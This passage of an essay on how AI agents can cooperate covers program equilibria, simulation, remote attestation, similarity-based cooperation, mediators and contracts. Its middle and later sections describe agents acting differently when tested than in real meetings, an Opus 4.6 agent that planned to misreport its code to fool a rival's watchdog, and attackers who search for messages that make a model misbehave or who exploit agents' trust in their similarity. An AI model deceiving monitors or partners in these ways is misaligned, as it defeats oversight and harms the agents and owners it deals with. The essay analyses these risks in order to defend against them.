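3. A proof that both cooperate would include a proof about each. So if "both cooperate" has a proof, both will cooperate.
4. Anyone with the two programs' code can prove step 3, and this is exactly what Löb's theorem requires.
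5. "Both cooperate" therefore has a proof. Each program finds it and cooperates.

The outcome depends on which action the programs try to prove. Two programs defect against each other if each cooperates *unless* it can prove that the other will defect, even though this rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The proof is the argument above with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, which earns it 3 when it could have taken 5. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the 5. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its partner will cooperate with it and that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, while FairBot passes. (The second proof needs an extra axiom, that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects when no proof of cooperation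 exists, and ordinary arithmetic cannot rule out such a proof without assuming that it is itself consistent.)

The table gives the payoffs when these programs meet. CooperateBot always cooperates, DefectBot always defects, and the row program's payoff comes first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **DefectBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
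| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three against every partner in the table, so a selfish owner should choose it. A benign owner has a reason to prefer FairBot, because PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot, which lowers the pair's total from 6 to 5. Barasz and colleagues defend exploitation with the example of a person who has a cold. The virus is in a sense cooperating by not mutating into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to reciprocate by infecting their friends. This argument is less convincing for a naive AI agent, whose client would bear the loss, than for a virus.

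A better argument for PrudentBot is that unconditional cooperators earn nothing in a population of PrudentBots and die out. In a population of FairBots, they can spread by drift, as they can among tit-for-tat players, and defectors can then invade.

An apparent CooperateBot may also be a test of how other programs treat it. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that an owner could randomly submit either CooperateBot or a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. A program that exploits CooperateBot would then lose the second program's cooperation.

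No program is best against every possible partner, because a partner can reward or punish any feature of the code it reads. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets a payoff of 3 from TrollBot, whereas PrudentBot gets 1. Barasz and colleagues don't expect anything like TrollBot to arise naturally, but a saboteur could write it to penalise agents that protect themselves.

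### Limits on time, and simulation

No program can implement FairBot exactly as described, because no procedure can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. Critch's version examines only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that the opponent will cooperate. Critch proved a form of Löb's theorem for such limited searches, and showed that two of these programs still cooperate if both limits are large enough. The programs can have different limits and otherwise different code, as long as each cooperates when it finds a suitable proof. If k is too small, both defect. Barasz and colleagues concede that the search might take intractably long.

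A simpler approach is for an agent to run its partner's program and copy whatever it does. But if both agents do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solved this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its partner and copies the result.

If ε is 5 per cent and two such programs meet, they simulate each other about 19 levels deep on average before one of them cooperates outright. The program one level up copies that move, as does each program above it, so both always cooperate.

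A program that always defects can exploit Oesterheld's program only when the latter cooperates outright, which it does with probability ε. Over all rounds, Oesterheld's program averages 0.95 points instead of 1, and the defector averages 1.2. The expected loss is ε points, however clever the partner is. The owner can choose ε, and setting it to 1 per cent cuts the loss to 0.01 points but raises the average simulation depth to 99.

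Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with simulations in place of earlier rounds. With the usual payoffs, a selfish partner does best by cooperating if ε is at most a third. If ε is 5 per cent, selfish agents do better using this program than always defecting, as long as m is below about 97 per cent. If each point a malicious agent gains does 10 points of harm to other benign agents, benign agents should still prefer the program while m is below about 65 per cent.

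Developers don't all have to choose the same method for their agents to cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that FairBot, the simulating program and a slightly modified PrudentBot all cooperate with one another. PrudentBot needs the change because the simulating program occasionally cooperates even with DefectBot. Tennenholtz's program cooperates with none of them.

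Cooperation through simulation is harder in larger groups. If each of three programs simulates the other two, every simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the number of simulations grows exponentially. It is also hard to know whom to punish, because a partner that defects in a simulation may only be retaliating against the third program. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which coordinates how deep the simulations go. They prove a folk theorem for any number of players using this shared sequence, and show that simulation without it cannot achieve everything that comparing code can. A platform could easily publish such a sequence, but the simulations may still take far too long to run.

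### Whether real agents can show their code

Language models are not short programs, and Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Filan and Oesterheld both regard the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs about a partner. Filan was unsure whether something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical because it works on a neural network without any proofs. But it requires a copy of the partner's model, and companies that sell access to their models have good reason not to hand them over. The simulated agent must also be unable to tell a simulation from a real meeting. Simple programs can't, because they receive the same kind of input in both. An AI agent with a clock, a memory or internet access might well notice a difference. A malicious one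 could then cooperate in every simulation, defect in the real meeting and take the full 5, and ε would no longer limit the loss.

A malicious agent can also show its partner false code. Barasz and colleagues describe the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as the most artificial part of their setup. Agents can already misrepresent what they are running. In Anthropic's turf war, where agents fought over which language to rewrite a program in, an Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version report that it was TypeScript, which would have led a rival's automatic watchdog to treat it as the rival's own work.

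The standard technical answer is *remote attestation*, in which a chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. The partner checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of programs it knows. Cloud companies rent out machines that can do this, mainly so that customers can check what software handles their data. Agents from different companies could also use it to decide whether to cooperate, but this still seems to be mostly a proposal.

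Attestation shows which program is running, but not what it will do. The fingerprint changes whenever the developer updates the model, so attestation is as fragile as Tennenholtz's program unless somebody maintains a list of approved versions. It also has to cover the agent's instructions, tools and memory, since the same model can serve a benign owner or a malicious one. Even then, an agent may pass the check and later read a message that makes it act maliciously. If the attacker owns the machine, the reliability of attestation also depends on how well the chip resists tampering.

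Openness can also help an exploiter. Oesterheld observed that trading firms hide how their programs work, because what one trader gains another usually loses. Reading FairBot's code doesn't help an agent exploit it, but language models offer no such guarantee. Someone with a copy of a model can privately try millions of messages until one makes it misbehave, then send that message to every agent that runs on it. An agent might therefore prefer to reveal only a little about itself. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes full transparency as often unrealistic and considers partial transparency instead, in which agents learn roughly how similar they are.

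### Similarity in place of code

Two copies of the same agent have a reason to cooperate even if neither can read the other's code. If they reason identically, both will cooperate or both will defect, so each can expect a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Philosophers call this the twin prisoner's dilemma, and they disagree about it because one twin's choice doesn't *cause* the other's. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, so it recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory also counts what the action reveals about the partner, so it recommends cooperating.

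The copies don't have to be perfect. If an agent thinks its partner will make the same choice with probability r, it expects 3r from cooperating and r + 5(1 − r) from defecting. On the evidential reasoning, it should cooperate if r is at least 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of AI agents on this idea. The agents predict their own actions as well as everything else, so they treat what they are about to do as evidence about similar agents, such as others built on the same base model. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each agent does what is best for it given how similar the agents really are. The paper proves that its idealised agents approach a weaker, subjective version, in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs. Agents may therefore settle into stable behaviour based on mistaken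 beliefs about how similar they are.

Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*. They report that agents built on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as language models) consistently reached stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally. Standard game theory predicts that such agents will all defect.

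By contrast, when Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. Anthropic's account is brief, so the cause is uncertain. Each agent may have planned to defect just before the others did, without realising that they would have the same idea.

In both results, similar agents behave alike. Their similarity prevents them from exploiting each other, but it doesn't determine whether they get 3 each or 1 each. They get 3 each only if they notice the similarity and act on it, as the planning agents of Meulemans and colleagues apparently did and Anthropic's did not.

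An attacker can take a popular model and instruct it to defect. The malicious copy shares its partner's abilities and habits but isn't deciding whether to cooperate, so the partner can't use its own decision to predict what the copy will do. Suppose a share m of an agent's apparent twins are malicious and the rest always make the same choice as the agent. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3(1 − m) and defecting has a payoff of 1, so a selfish agent should cooperate if m is at most two-thirds. If the benign twins match its choice only 90 per cent of the time, the limit falls to about 57 per cent.

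Below these limits, malicious twins exploit the agent every time they meet it, whereas they could never exploit FairBot. They are also unusually well placed to do so, because an attacker can run its own copy of the model with ordinary instructions, see whether it cooperates, and choose its victims accordingly.

Current models do not judge similarity carefully. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine language models a score that supposedly measured how similar they were to their partner. The score's effect varied drastically between models. Gemini, Grok and Qwen-30B cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. Cooperation based on similarity became very difficult with more than two players.

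Models cooperated about as much when their similarity scores came from arbitrary random controls as when the scores were meaningful, so Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, calls this sort of cooperation poorly grounded. Models that read another model's reasoning also consistently rated themselves as highly similar to it. An attacker might only need to tell such an agent that the two are alike to get it to cooperate.

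### Mediators and contracts

Agents that can't inspect each other may still be able to bind themselves, for example by handing the decision to a trusted mediator whose plan everyone knows in advance. Suppose the mediator cooperates on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If its partner also delegates, an agent gets 3 by delegating and at most 1 by refusing. If its partner acts for itself, the agent gets the same by delegating as by defecting. So an agent never does worse by delegating, whatever the share of malicious agents. A malicious agent facing one that delegates meets defection if it stays out and has to cooperate if it delegates too.

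Cooperation now depends on the mediator being trustworthy, and agents that try to replace it by talking among themselves need many more honest members or better tools. Exchanging promises doesn't work as well. If two agents each promise to cooperate if the other does, they keep their promises whether both cooperate or both defect. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* warns that conditional commitments can be circular or leave the outcome open in this way. The mediator avoids the problem because its action depends only on who has delegated.

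A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose both agents agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the victim 3 points. An agent then gets 3 points for cooperating, whatever its partner does, but only 2 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for defecting against a defector. Selfish agents that have signed will therefore cooperate, and if a malicious one defects anyway, its cooperating partner still gets 3. If an agent refuses to sign, its partner can defect.

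This protection works only if someone can tell good results from junk and can collect the payment. An attacker with an empty account can't pay, so the agents would have to leave deposits beforehand. A deposit of 3 points is useless if the attacker steals a password worth a thousand.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared these arrangements with repetition and reputation. They proved that all four can in principle support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, this requires that agents be likely enough to play again, and the proof for reputation also assumes that agents can see the histories of a partner's past partners as well as the partner's own. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so they tested which arrangements worked in practice.

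The study used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers prompted every agent to maximise its own points. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other. Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, and agents saw the last three rounds. Under mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, and the agents voted on which to use. The researchers ran most combinations of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

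In the results below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the outcome of a simulation in which better-scoring models became more common. The researchers couldn't run that simulation for reputation.

| Arrangement | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, including the histories of past partners | 23 | – |
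| Reputation, partner's own history only | 32 | – |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

Without any arrangement, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, scored below zero because the others exploited it, and disappeared under selection.

Reputation did surprisingly badly, and giving agents more history made the results worse. Agents were *less* likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Tewolde suggests that contracts make the changed incentives explicit, whereas agents given a history must each work out what it implies without a shared norm for interpreting it. This would fit the success of gossip in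 Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where agents read one another's judgements as well as the facts.

CoopEval did not include malicious participants. All the agents were instructed to be selfish, and Tewolde describes tests against deceptive or exploitative adversaries as ongoing work. The scores of individual models still suggest which models might exploit others. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 114, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice", and found that this usually stopped being a problem once selection had made the occasional defectors, GPT-4o and Qwen, less common. Selection wouldn't remove a malicious agent whose owner keeps paying for it, so the near-perfect scores in the last column don't apply to a population that always contains some malicious agents.

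An attacker could also exploit the voting stage. In a two-player game, if each agent votes only for its own proposal, the vote is tied. CoopEval breaks ties at random, so the malicious agent's contract or mediator would win half the time. The other agent could still reject the contract or refuse to delegate, but only if it read the terms closely enough to notice the trap. All six models are well behind the current frontier. Newer ones may be better at noticing such traps, but attackers can also use newer models to draft the terms.
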